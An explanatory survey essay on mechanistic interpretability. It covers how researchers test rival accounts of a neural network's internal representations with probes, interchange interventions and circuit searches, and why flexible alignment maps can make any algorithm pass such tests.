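# Settling disputes between equally supported interpretations of a neural network's internal representations

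## What an interpretation claims and when two are equally supported

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by what happens inside it. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers choose the arrangement of the units and a training procedure, which then adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the steps the finished network follows. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

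Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that a network is a closed and fully controlled system, so a researcher can read and overwrite any number in it as often as she likes. But she cannot tell from the numbers alone what they stand for. Two groups with complete access to the same network can therefore reach different accounts of what its internal states represent, and both accounts can pass every test the groups have agreed to run.

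### Activations, features and what they stand for

For each input, every unit produces a number called its activation. The units are arranged in layers, and later layers take the outputs of earlier ones as input. The activations of one layer form a vector, a list of numbers that specifies a point in a space with one dimension per unit. For example, a layer of two units maps each input to a point on a plane. The layers of large language models have thousands of units, so nobody can picture the space, but the geometry works the same way.

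The easiest interpretation to understand concerns a single unit. Barez and colleagues imagine a unit whose activation is high whenever the word "blue" occurs and close to zero otherwise. When a researcher alters that activation, the output shifts towards or away from blue things. Real units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look at directions in activation space, meaning fixed proportions in which several units rise and fall together. A feature is any unit, direction or other pattern of activation that researchers take to stand for one thing.

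Researchers also use "feature" for what is represented. A philosopher's essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from well-known papers. In some passages a feature is a curve detector inside the network, and in others it is a dog's snout in the picture. Philosophers distinguish between the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, and the content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

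*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends distinguishing a representation's content from its vehicle because this separates research into what a network represents from research into which internal states do the representing. The distinction also separates two kinds of dispute. Two researchers may agree that a certain direction in an image classifier drives the label "dog" but disagree about whether its content is dogs or fluffy-looking things. Others may agree that the network represents dogs but disagree about which layer contains the vehicle.

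A full interpretation has to specify both an algorithm and a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call these the "what" and the "where" of a mechanistic explanation. In their example of a network that recognises rectangles, some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final part checks that there are four right angles. The mapping, or alignment map, specifies which activations count as "right angle present" and which as "right angle absent". The map is needed to test the claim, which must meet a consistency condition: running part of the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating first and then running the matching part of the algorithm.

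### Behaviour, decoding and intervention

Researchers use three sorts of evidence to defend an interpretation. The oldest and easiest to gather is behaviour, meaning the outputs the network produces for given inputs. To find out whether the classifier responds to dogs or to fluffiness, one might show it a shorn poodle and a fluffy cushion. Williams and colleagues argue that the field underrates such tests, since odd results in edge cases and patterns of failure can reveal the algorithm the network uses. But many different procedures can compute the same thing, so two networks with identical outputs may still differ inside.

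In decoding, the researcher trains a second, usually very simple model, called a probe, to predict some property of the input or output from the activations of one layer. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the layer carries information about that property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. A successful probe shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network might influence both. A probe can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe for the sentiment of film reviews achieved better than trivial accuracy on a language model with random weights.

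A toy network from Geiger and colleagues shows that a unit can carry information the network doesn't use. The network receives three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. It has three middle units. The first holds x + y, the second holds x + y + z, and the third holds z. The output copies only the second unit. A probe on the first unit recovers x + y without error, even though that unit has no effect on the output.

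Intervention closes this gap. The researcher changes some activations while the network is running, for example by setting a unit to zero or pushing a whole layer along some direction, and leaves the rest of the computation alone. If the output changes, the altered activations have an effect on it. Joshi and colleagues again draw only a narrow conclusion. If altering activations at some layer changes how often the chatbot refuses, they conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions of the test. The intervention may have altered the mechanism of refusal, or only something that can disturb it.

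### An interchange intervention, step by step

Setting a unit to zero shows that it matters but reveals little about what it represents. An interchange intervention is more informative because it replaces activations with ones the same network produced for a different input, and the interpretation predicts exactly what should happen. Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three digits. A hypothesis might be that the network first computes x + y, stores that sum at a certain location, and then adds z.

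The researcher runs the network on a base input, say 1, 2, 3, and gets 6. She runs it on a source input, 4, 5, 6, and records the activation at the location being tested. Then she runs the base input again, but overwrites that location with the recorded activation and lets the network finish. If the hypothesis is right, the location now holds 4 + 5 = 9, the network still adds the 3 from the base input, and the output is 12, which neither input would produce on its own.

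Overwriting each middle unit in turn tests the probe's result in the toy network more strictly. Overwriting the first unit, where the probe found x + y, leaves the output at 6 because nothing downstream uses that unit. Overwriting the second gives 15 because that unit holds the whole total. Overwriting the third gives 6 again. None of these outputs is the 12 that the hypothesis predicts, so no single middle unit plays the role the hypothesis assigns to x + y.

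One swap could come out right by luck, so researchers repeat the procedure over many pairs of inputs and report the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. This share is the interchange-intervention accuracy. For an algorithm A with a variable V, a network M with a location L that supposedly stores V, and n possible inputs, it is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s}\mathbf{1}\big[A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)=M_{L\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

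Here $A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on base b when V is set to the value it takes on source s, $M_{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output after the corresponding swap, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. For the first middle unit of the toy network, they match only when x + y is the same in both inputs, which gives an accuracy of 6.7 per cent. With large networks, researchers cannot try every pair, so they use a random sample.

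A network can give the right output for every input and still not get a perfect score. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tiny network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The proposed algorithm stores each input at its own middle unit and then combines them. In the actual network, the first unit holds 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and the other holds 0.05 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. The output is "true" when the two units add up to more than 1. The network gives the right answer for all four possible pairs of inputs, and the total is 1.05 when both inputs are true.

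If we run the network on the base input (false, true) but overwrite the first unit with its activation from the source input (true, false), both stored values in the algorithm are now "true", so the output should be "true". But the units add up to 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, which is less than 1, so the network outputs "false". The swap reveals that each unit, which supposedly depends on only one input, also depends slightly on the other. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an accuracy of 81.25 per cent.

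*Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that ordinary behavioural accuracy is the special case of this measure in which base and source are always the same input. The method also extends to variables that occupy a direction instead of a single unit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) first rotates the coordinates of a layer and then swaps values along the new axes. Recent work such as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the score to measure an algorithm's faithfulness to a network. The score always applies to an algorithm and an alignment map together.

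### When two accounts really compete

Many interpretations that seem to conflict are compatible. Some are the same account in different coordinates. For example, one analyst might read two numbers in a layer as a position's distances east and north, while another reads them as its distances north-east and north-west. Each description can be converted into the other without loss, so there is nothing to settle.

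Barez and colleagues distinguish layers where the network applies a separate operation to each unit, which gives the individual units a special status, from places where no operation singles out any axis and a rotation preserves the computation. An analyst who describes a representation along certain axes makes a further claim by adding that the computation uses those axes. That claim can be false in layers where the network operates on each unit separately.

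Other pairs of interpretations describe the network at different levels of detail. For example, one analyst says that a network sorts a list, and another specifies the comparisons and swaps it uses to do so. Both can be right, just as it can be true both that a nerve cell fires and that channels in its membrane open. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) therefore defines an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction.

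The remaining case is two interpretations that cannot both be true. Sun and Toneva study a task in which a network is given ten numbers between 1 and 10 and must decide whether each number occurs exactly once. One analyst says that the network sorts the list and compares it with 1 to 10, and another says that it checks for duplicates without sorting. Both procedures give the right answer for every list, and changing the coordinates or the level of detail does not turn one into the other. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible when they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but differ either in the algorithm or in where the network carries it out.

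This definition still includes some cases that are not real conflicts. Networks contain much redundancy, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that several pathways may each be sufficient for the same output. A network could in principle sort and check for duplicates in parallel, or keep two copies of the same sum. The claim that it contains a sorting procedure would then be compatible with the claim that it contains a duplicate check. The accounts conflict only if each analyst claims to have found the only procedure, or the only location, on which the output depends.

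### Missing evidence and missing facts

Two incompatible accounts are equally supported when they score the same on every test that the analysts have agreed to use. One of them may still be true, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* shows. Someone has spent 10 dollars on apples at 1 dollar each and oranges at 2 dollars each. She may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The choice between these accounts is underdetermined, meaning that the available evidence is not enough to establish which is true. A receipt would settle the question. If the receipt has been destroyed, the question may never be settled, but she still bought a definite number of oranges.

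Indeterminacy is a stronger condition, in which no fact, known or unknown, makes one of the rival accounts the true one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, W. V. O. Quine held that translation between languages is indeterminate in this way, so no single translation is the correct one.

Underdetermination and indeterminacy can look the same from the evidence alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Newton's belief that the universe as a whole is at rest. Newton's laws make exactly the same predictions if the universe is drifting at a constant speed in some direction. One may suppose that it has a true speed that nobody can measure, or that the theory should not include such a speed at all. Measurements cannot decide between these responses, because the results are the same either way. So even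 a persistent tie between two interpretations of a network establishes at most underdetermination. Establishing indeterminacy requires a separate argument that the evidence already includes every fact that could have made one of the interpretations right.

A set of criteria has identifiability when exactly one explanation can satisfy it. Méloux and colleagues borrow the idea from statistics, and they found that current criteria lack it in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Joshi and colleagues describe a slightly weaker property, identification "up to an equivalence class", in which the evidence picks out a group of explanations but not one member of the group. In practice this would be enough if the members differed only in their coordinates, but not if the group included both sorting and duplicate-checking, since the dispute is about which of those the network does. Analysts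 can always shrink the group by adding a criterion, such as a preference for the shortest explanation, but then they need a reason to think that the shortest explanation is the true one.

The till receipt is an independent standard, meaning evidence about the right interpretation that does not come from the method or criteria in dispute. Such evidence is occasionally available for neural networks. Sun and Toneva wrote six networks by hand for the ten-number task, four that sort and two that count, so they knew the right interpretation of each before testing it. Trained networks come with no such record. One kind of internal evidence can sometimes check another, as when an interchange intervention corrects a probe. But this helps only if the analysts trust the intervention, and it cannot settle the dispute when both interpretations pass.

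When incompatible accounts of a trained network are equally supported so far, can evidence about the network alone settle which is right, or does that always take an independent standard from outside? Evidence about the network alone includes its weights, activations and outputs, and the effects of any intervention on it.

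## A small logic network with tens of thousands of valid explanations

A large network has too many candidate explanations to test them all, so a researcher who finds one that passes every test cannot tell how many others would pass too. In February 2025, Méloux and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks small enough for a computer to check the candidates one by one. The networks learned logical functions. The main example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

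### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

There are several ways to build exclusive-or from simpler operations. One algorithm computes "(a or b) and not (a and b)". It checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, and it answers "true" if at least one is but not both. Another computes "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". It looks for a alone and for b alone, and answers "true" if it finds either. With 1 for true and 0 for false, these are the values the two algorithms compute along the way:

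| a | b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Interventions might distinguish the two algorithms, although behaviour cannot, since their last columns match and cover every possible input. Suppose the base input is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 0). If the network stores "a and b" somewhere, overwriting that location with its value from the source should turn the output from false to true, because "a or b" is still 1. If the network instead stores "a and not b" and "b and not a", overwriting them should change nothing, because both values are 0 on both inputs.

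In some networks, this kind of evidence is enough to choose between the two algorithms. Suppose one unit, P, adds the two inputs, and another, Q, is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The output is P − 2Q, and anything above 0.5 counts as true. P and Q each have the same activation on (0, 1) as on (1, 0), so this layer cannot distinguish a alone from b alone, as the second algorithm requires. The first algorithm fits perfectly, because P is above zero when "a or b" is true, Q holds "a and b", and every possible swap gives the predicted output. Whether the two algorithms tie therefore depends on the network that computes exclusive-or.

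### Circuit first and algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues divide existing research into two strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, or "where-then-what", researchers look for a circuit that still gives the network's answers when they remove all the other units and connections. They then interpret the circuit by assigning a logic gate to each unit and specifying which of the unit's activations count as true. The explanation is valid if the circuit makes no errors and the units' truth values always agree with the assigned gates.

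Researchers who use the algorithm-first, or "what-then-where", approach start with a written algorithm and search the network for places that could hold its intermediate values. In this approach, an explanation is valid if its interchange-intervention accuracy is 100 per cent. Méloux and colleagues counted only minimal mappings, which stop matching the algorithm if any part is removed.

In the main example, the circuit-first search found 85 circuits that reproduced exclusive-or perfectly. Each had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs. The algorithm-first search found 159 perfect minimal mappings, although it covered only two candidate algorithms.

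A circuit with a handful of units can have hundreds of interpretations, and the unit P above shows how. Its activations on the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. P computes "or" if an analyst draws the line between false and true just above 0, and "and" if the line is just below 2. In the two-unit network the second reading fails, because P and Q would then both stand for "and", and the interpretation could not distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 1). But if we add a third unit that is active only on (0, 0), both readings of P are consistent. The analyst can also reverse the labels, counting high activations as false, which turns "or" into "neither". Other units allow similar choices, so the number of possible combinations multiplies with each unit.

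Reversing the labels is like changing coordinates and leaves no dispute to settle, so the total of 45,500 overstates the disagreement to the extent that it separately counts explanations that differ only in this way. Moving the line matters more because it changes which inputs the unit treats alike.

The algorithm-first result is harder to explain away, since the two algorithms compute different things. Both can pass because researchers test each one only at the locations in its own mapping, and a perfect score at one set of units reveals little about what happens at another. The network may contain both procedures, a redundancy that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from the same research group, calls overdetermination. The two accounts would then be compatible, and it would be a mistake to call either one the network's only algorithm.

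The count of 85 circuits is exact for this network because the search was exhaustive. The count of 159 mappings is a lower bound because exclusive-or can be written in other ways, such as "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", and each might have its own mappings.

### Larger networks, more tasks and handwritten digits

The number of valid explanations grew with the size of the network. One would expect this, because larger networks have many more possible subsets of connections. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each and one output has 10 connections, so there are 1,024 ways to choose which to keep. With three units per hidden layer there are 18 connections and 262,144 ways, and with four there are 28 connections and over 268 million ways. Most of these subsets don't work, but the number that do also grows. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through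 Circuit Analysis*, a later study of small networks trained on logical functions, also found significantly more equivalent circuits in wider networks.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the length of training and the noise in the data, and many explanations remained. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number but still left more than one. A plausible reason for the reduction is that a network with more functions to compute has fewer spare units. The later study also found a link to task complexity, which strongly predicted how many circuits were equivalent. When the task was simplified, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway while the number of redundant circuits rose. So a large number of circuits does not always mean that the network computes its answer in many different ways.

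Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, to see whether the problem was limited to toy logic tasks. They found 3,209 valid circuits. This too is a lower bound, because a network that takes whole images as input has too many possible circuits to search exhaustively.

### Attempts to break the tie

Choosing the sparsest circuit (the one with the fewest parts), as many researchers would, does not work on the small networks, because many incompatible circuits are both faithful and minimal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes a network in which two minimal explanations are mirror images. Swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so any preference that treats equivalent explanations equally must rank them the same.

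Even if there were a single sparsest circuit, it might not be the right one. Ordinary training rewards correct answers and does not penalise the use of extra units, so a small circuit that works alone may differ from what the whole network does. Training networks to be sparse does not help much either, since the study of small logical networks found only a weak correlation between such training and uniqueness.

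Stricter causal tests have done better at separating equally supported circuits. An online series tested a tiny exclusive-or network with two hidden layers of two units each. Two of its circuits, numbered 34 and 44, had matched the full network equally well on noisy and unusual inputs. In *poking and editing the circuits*, the experimenters overwrote units that the circuit and the full network shared, then compared the effects on the two outputs. When the new activations came from the normal range, circuit 34 tracked the full network slightly better than circuit 44. When they were extreme, nearly all candidates passed, probably because the units reach a ceiling and stop responding. But extreme changes to the supposedly irrelevant units outside a circuit altered the full network's output, whichever circuit the experimenters chose.

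The next instalment, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, made use of that result. It compares a run on a clean input with a run on a corrupted one and asks about each circuit:

- Sufficiency: if the circuit's clean activations go into the corrupted run, does the clean output come back?
- Necessity: if the circuit's corrupted activations go into the clean run, is the clean output lost?
- Completeness: if everything outside the circuit gets its clean activations in the corrupted run, does the output stay wrong, as it should if the circuit left nothing out?
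- Independence: if everything outside the circuit gets corrupted activations in the clean run, does the output survive?

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only one set of units, that of circuit 34, scored highest for both completeness and independence. Evidence from inside the network therefore distinguished between circuits that behaviour and milder interventions had not. It still did not identify a single explanation, because several versions of circuit 34 used the same units with different connections, and all had the same scores.

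This is one network with four hidden units, but the pattern agrees with a more general argument in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. When too many explanations fit because the allowed explanations are too flexible, the remedy is to restrict them, for example by requiring simplicity. If the cause is redundant pathways in the network, the remedy is a richer set of interventions. Adding tests can never enlarge the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but it may not shrink the set to one, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate two pathways.

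The same limit applies to using several criteria at once. Méloux and colleagues suggest this approach for anyone who thinks that real understanding requires a unique explanation, and they point to inner interpretability, a framework in which an explanation must satisfy many criteria. Sun and Toneva likewise treat a match under interchange interventions as necessary for a valid interpretation, and think the field also needs further theory. A match is even weaker evidence when researchers allow very flexible alignment maps, which can produce high scores for algorithms that the network does not carry out.

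### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether it matters that a network has many valid explanations. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict and change what a network does. An engineer who wants a chatbot to stop refusing harmless requests needs an intervention that works, and her explanation is no worse because thousands of others would have served her equally well. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view by Nanda and colleagues (2025), who propose that researchers choose measurable tasks on which success would bring them closer to their real goal, then judge interpretability by the results. This approach has had some success. Concepts extracted from a chess program have improved the play of grandmasters, and researchers can induce refusals by adding a suitable vector to a model's activations.

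Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatist does need identifiability. Success on a test task is a reason to expect success elsewhere only if the test rules out rival explanations that would fail in the new setting. They point out that edits to a model's knowledge can stop working when someone rephrases the question, and that probes fail when the kind of input changes.

This reply seems right, but it supports a weaker requirement than a unique explanation. The pragmatist needs the surviving explanations to agree about whatever she plans to do, and Joshi and colleagues themselves say that different tasks need different degrees of identification. Steering a model may only require finding the group of directions that contains a concept, but editing one piece of knowledge requires finding the individual elements.

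Exclusive-or is an unusually favourable case for the pragmatist. It has only four possible inputs, so two explanations that agree on all four can never disagree about behaviour. Language models constantly receive new inputs, and explanations that agree on the test set may disagree on those.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees with pragmatists that the right kind of explanation depends on one's purpose. But once researchers have stated which questions an explanation must answer, which forms it may take and how they will measure its errors, they can no longer choose the result freely. If several explanations fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one arbitrarily. It adds that someone who believes the network implements one true algorithm has even more reason to care about identifiability, since she needs evidence that singles that algorithm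 out. An engineer can accept the pragmatic reply and carry on without knowing which algorithm the network uses, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to find out.

### From toy networks to language models

It isn't obvious whether larger models should have more valid explanations or fewer. They have far more possible circuits, which suggests more explanations, but they also learn many tasks at once, and learning several tasks lowered the count in the small networks. Experiments so far show that language models also have multiple valid circuits. They have not shown the same for algorithms, because nobody can list, let alone test, every candidate algorithm for a language model.

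Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied GPT-2, an early language model, on a standard task. Given a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They searched for a circuit that can do this with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. Both circuits had 100 per cent accuracy. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, out of roughly 32,500 in the model, and they shared only 96. That is 4.1 per cent of the connections used by either circuit, close to what one would expect by chance. Twenty circuits found this way had 11 connections in common. Without the penalty, twenty circuits found from different random starting points had only 20 in common.

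Their mathematical explanation also helps make sense of the small networks. Under certain assumptions, each connection adds its own small contribution to the final answer. The number of ways to select connections grows so fast with the model's size that some very different selections must add up to nearly the same total. If the model scores the right answer far enough above the alternatives, the small remaining difference does not change the model's answer.

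To test extreme sparsity, Chen and colleagues also searched within the 11 shared connections and found a circuit of only three that gets 86.7 per cent of the sentences right on its own. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, and they conclude that even the smallest circuit has no indispensable part. But removing any two reduced the full model's accuracy to between 31 and 32 per cent, so the three connections matter as a group. Chen and colleagues found good circuits that avoided all three only after separating the sentences by the order of the names, which suggests that the twenty circuits are more closely related than their small overlap implies.

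Two circuits with different connections may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a repeated sequence, producing "D" after "A B C D ... A B C". The researchers searched separately with common and rare words and found visibly different circuits. But circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99 per cent of their performance. Swapping activations between common-word and rare-word inputs also worked.

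To check whether these tests could detect a difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules, and confirmed that six of the models used different components for each rule. The same tests detected the difference. They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable descriptions of the same mechanism. Some of the 85 exclusive-or circuits may be related in the same way, but this would not reconcile the two algorithms. The finding also does not hold everywhere. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), different circuits from a language model were not interchangeable.

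*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the exhaustive search on small networks. Yavuz asked three language models of one to two billion parameters two-step questions, such as who the enemy of the main character of The Lion King is. The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, he selected 12 units and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. In most cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer, whereas replacing the activations of 12 random units never had this effect.

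A group of 12 units has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. A few units were often enough to change the model's preference. Two subsets with no unit in common each changed it for 3 of the 10 questions on which the full group worked in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. An analyst who had found only one of these subsets could have taken it for the mechanism. *Position* (2026), a paper on unstated assumptions in interpretability, notes that studies of this kind typically assume that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, and names a well-known study of GPT-2 that does not state this assumption.

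Separate subsets were more common when the model's initial preference for the right answer was weak (13 of 15 questions) than when it was strong (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this pattern is more a lead for further work than a finding. It only partly fits the mathematical account, because a strong preference should leave more room for small differences between circuits but also takes a larger push to overturn.

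Studying a second network trained on the same task does not solve the problem either. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 networks that read a string of binary digits and track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 were always right. A set of units counted as carrying the answer if more than 90 per cent of interchange interventions succeeded. The smallest such set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

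## Intervention tests that any algorithm can pass

Interventions have been the strongest evidence so far. They showed that a network did not use a sum that a probe had found in it, and they distinguished circuits that could not be told apart by behaviour. But an interchange intervention depends on an alignment map, which determines what the researcher swaps. Researchers usually search for a map that makes the swaps produce the predicted results. If the search has no limits, it can find such a map even for an algorithm that the network doesn't carry out.

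### Where the map enters the test

Causal abstraction is the theory behind interchange interventions. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be translated into the algorithm's so that interventions on the network match interventions on the algorithm. In the strictest version, each variable of the algorithm occupies its own group of units. A variable need not occupy whole units, though, so researchers usually re-express the activations in new coordinates before swapping any values.

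Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, define an alignment map φ as a reversible function from a layer's activations to an equally long list of new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for the algorithm's variable V, and a swap replaces only those:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_s)_V,\ \phi(h_b)_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the layer's activations on the base and source inputs. The researcher translates both with φ, takes V's coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, translates the mixture back into activations $h'$, and runs the rest of the network on them. She can find φ with distributed alignment search, which keeps the network's weights fixed and trains φ to make the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. She then measures the interchange-intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

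The researcher has to decide beforehand what kind of function φ may be. If φ leaves the activations unchanged, she assumes that V occupies whole units. If φ is linear, typically a rotation, she assumes that V occupies certain directions, which is the linear representation hypothesis. If φ is non-linear, it can bend the space, so V may follow a curve or a more complicated shape. The definition of causal abstraction permits all three kinds of function.

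### Any algorithm, any network

In July 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that without a limit on φ the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can form a list, even an endless one. Texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
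- In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

Most of these assumptions are easy to accept for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the usual design for language models, almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct when its weights are random, if one ignores rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, but they cite evidence that it seems to hold in practice.

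The proof constructs a map φ that nobody would call an interpretation. No two inputs produce the same activations, so φ can assign each input a unique number and write a version of that number into every new coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, which determines the value of any variable the algorithm might compute. After a swap, V's coordinate holds the source input's number and the others hold the base input's. No ordinary input produces such a mixture, so the network's normal operation doesn't constrain how φ translates it back. In the proof, φ translates it into activations that make the network give whatever output the algorithm predicts.

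There are always enough such activations. The mixtures, like the inputs, are countable. A small enough change to a suitable setting of the activations leaves the output the same, so each output has a continuous region containing uncountably many suitable settings. The proof then repeats the construction layer by layer.

### Four points and two algorithms

For example, suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and a layer of two units that copy them. The rest of the network outputs "true" if the two units differ by more than 0.5, so it computes exclusive-or. The four inputs produce four distinct points in the layer: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

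The two algorithms for exclusive-or from the previous section each store one variable. The first, called "both", stores "a and b", and the second, called "a alone", stores "a and not b". The table shows the output that each predicts after its stored variable is swapped, with "both" before the slash and "a alone" after it.

| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
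| (0, 0) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The algorithms disagree about six of the sixteen pairs, so at least one of them should fail a fair test. We can number the four points from 1 to 4 and let φ map point n to (n, n), with the first new coordinate standing for the stored variable. If the base is point 4, originally (1, 1), and the source is point 1, originally (0, 0), their new coordinates are (4, 4) and (1, 1). Replacing the base's first new coordinate with the source's gives the mixture (1, 4).

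The analyst may translate (1, 4) back into any pair of activations she has not yet used. The "both" algorithm predicts "true" here, so to support it she picks (3, 0), where the units differ by 3. The "a alone" algorithm predicts "false", so to support it she picks (3, 3). She handles the other eleven mixtures the same way, using (4, 0), (5, 0) and so on for "true" and (4, 4), (5, 5) and so on for "false". Both algorithms score 100 per cent on the same unchanged network, which only holds the two inputs and compares them.

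No linear map could have done this. In a linear swap, the change to the base depends only on the difference between source and base, and reversing the difference reverses the change. The "both" algorithm predicts "true" for base (1, 1) with source (0, 0), but "false" for base (0, 0) with source (1, 1). The units are equal in both bases, and opposite changes leave them equally far apart, so the network has to give the same output in both cases. The "a alone" algorithm fails for the same reason, with base (0, 0) and source (0, 1) as one case and base (1, 1) and source (1, 0) as the other.

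The example also shows why interventions did settle the dispute about the network with units P and Q in the previous section. That layer had the same activations on (0, 1) as on (1, 0), which violates the assumption that inputs stay distinct, so even an unrestricted map could not tell those two inputs apart.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

Proving that a map exists does not mean anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. Their non-linear maps were small reversible neural networks.

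The first task was hierarchical equality. The input consists of four short vectors, and the network must decide whether comparing the first vector with the second gives the same result as comparing the third with the fourth. A network with three layers of 16 units did this almost perfectly. One proposed algorithm computes both comparisons and then compares the results, and another stores only the result of the left-hand comparison. With linear maps, the scores for both algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, as in earlier work, which would suggest that the comparisons are in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer, so they could no longer be used to locate the comparisons.

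The most complex map also scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights. However, none of the trained maps could fit the algorithm that copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step. Its score stayed around 50 per cent, which is chance for a yes-or-no answer. Further experiments suggested that the vector was present in the activations but that the maps were too small to use it. In practice, then, a flexible map lets many algorithms pass, but not necessarily all.

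The other experiments tested Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the GPT-2 study in the previous section. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to pick the name. With a non-linear map at the middle layer, the algorithm reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on models of every size with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the right answers after a swap must come from the map. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a network that can do the task.

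Training did reduce how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with the model's own performance.

This pattern is evidence about the network because the same maps failed on the same network before it was trained. Researchers can interpret a high score only if they also know how flexible the map was and how well a map of that kind does on an untrained network.

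### What linear maps may miss

Allowing only linear maps, the obvious remedy, can lead an analyst to reject a true interpretation. Networks are non-linear functions and may not store information along straight directions, in which case a linear search may miss a variable that the network uses. But if the analyst allows any map, she can confirm a false interpretation. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

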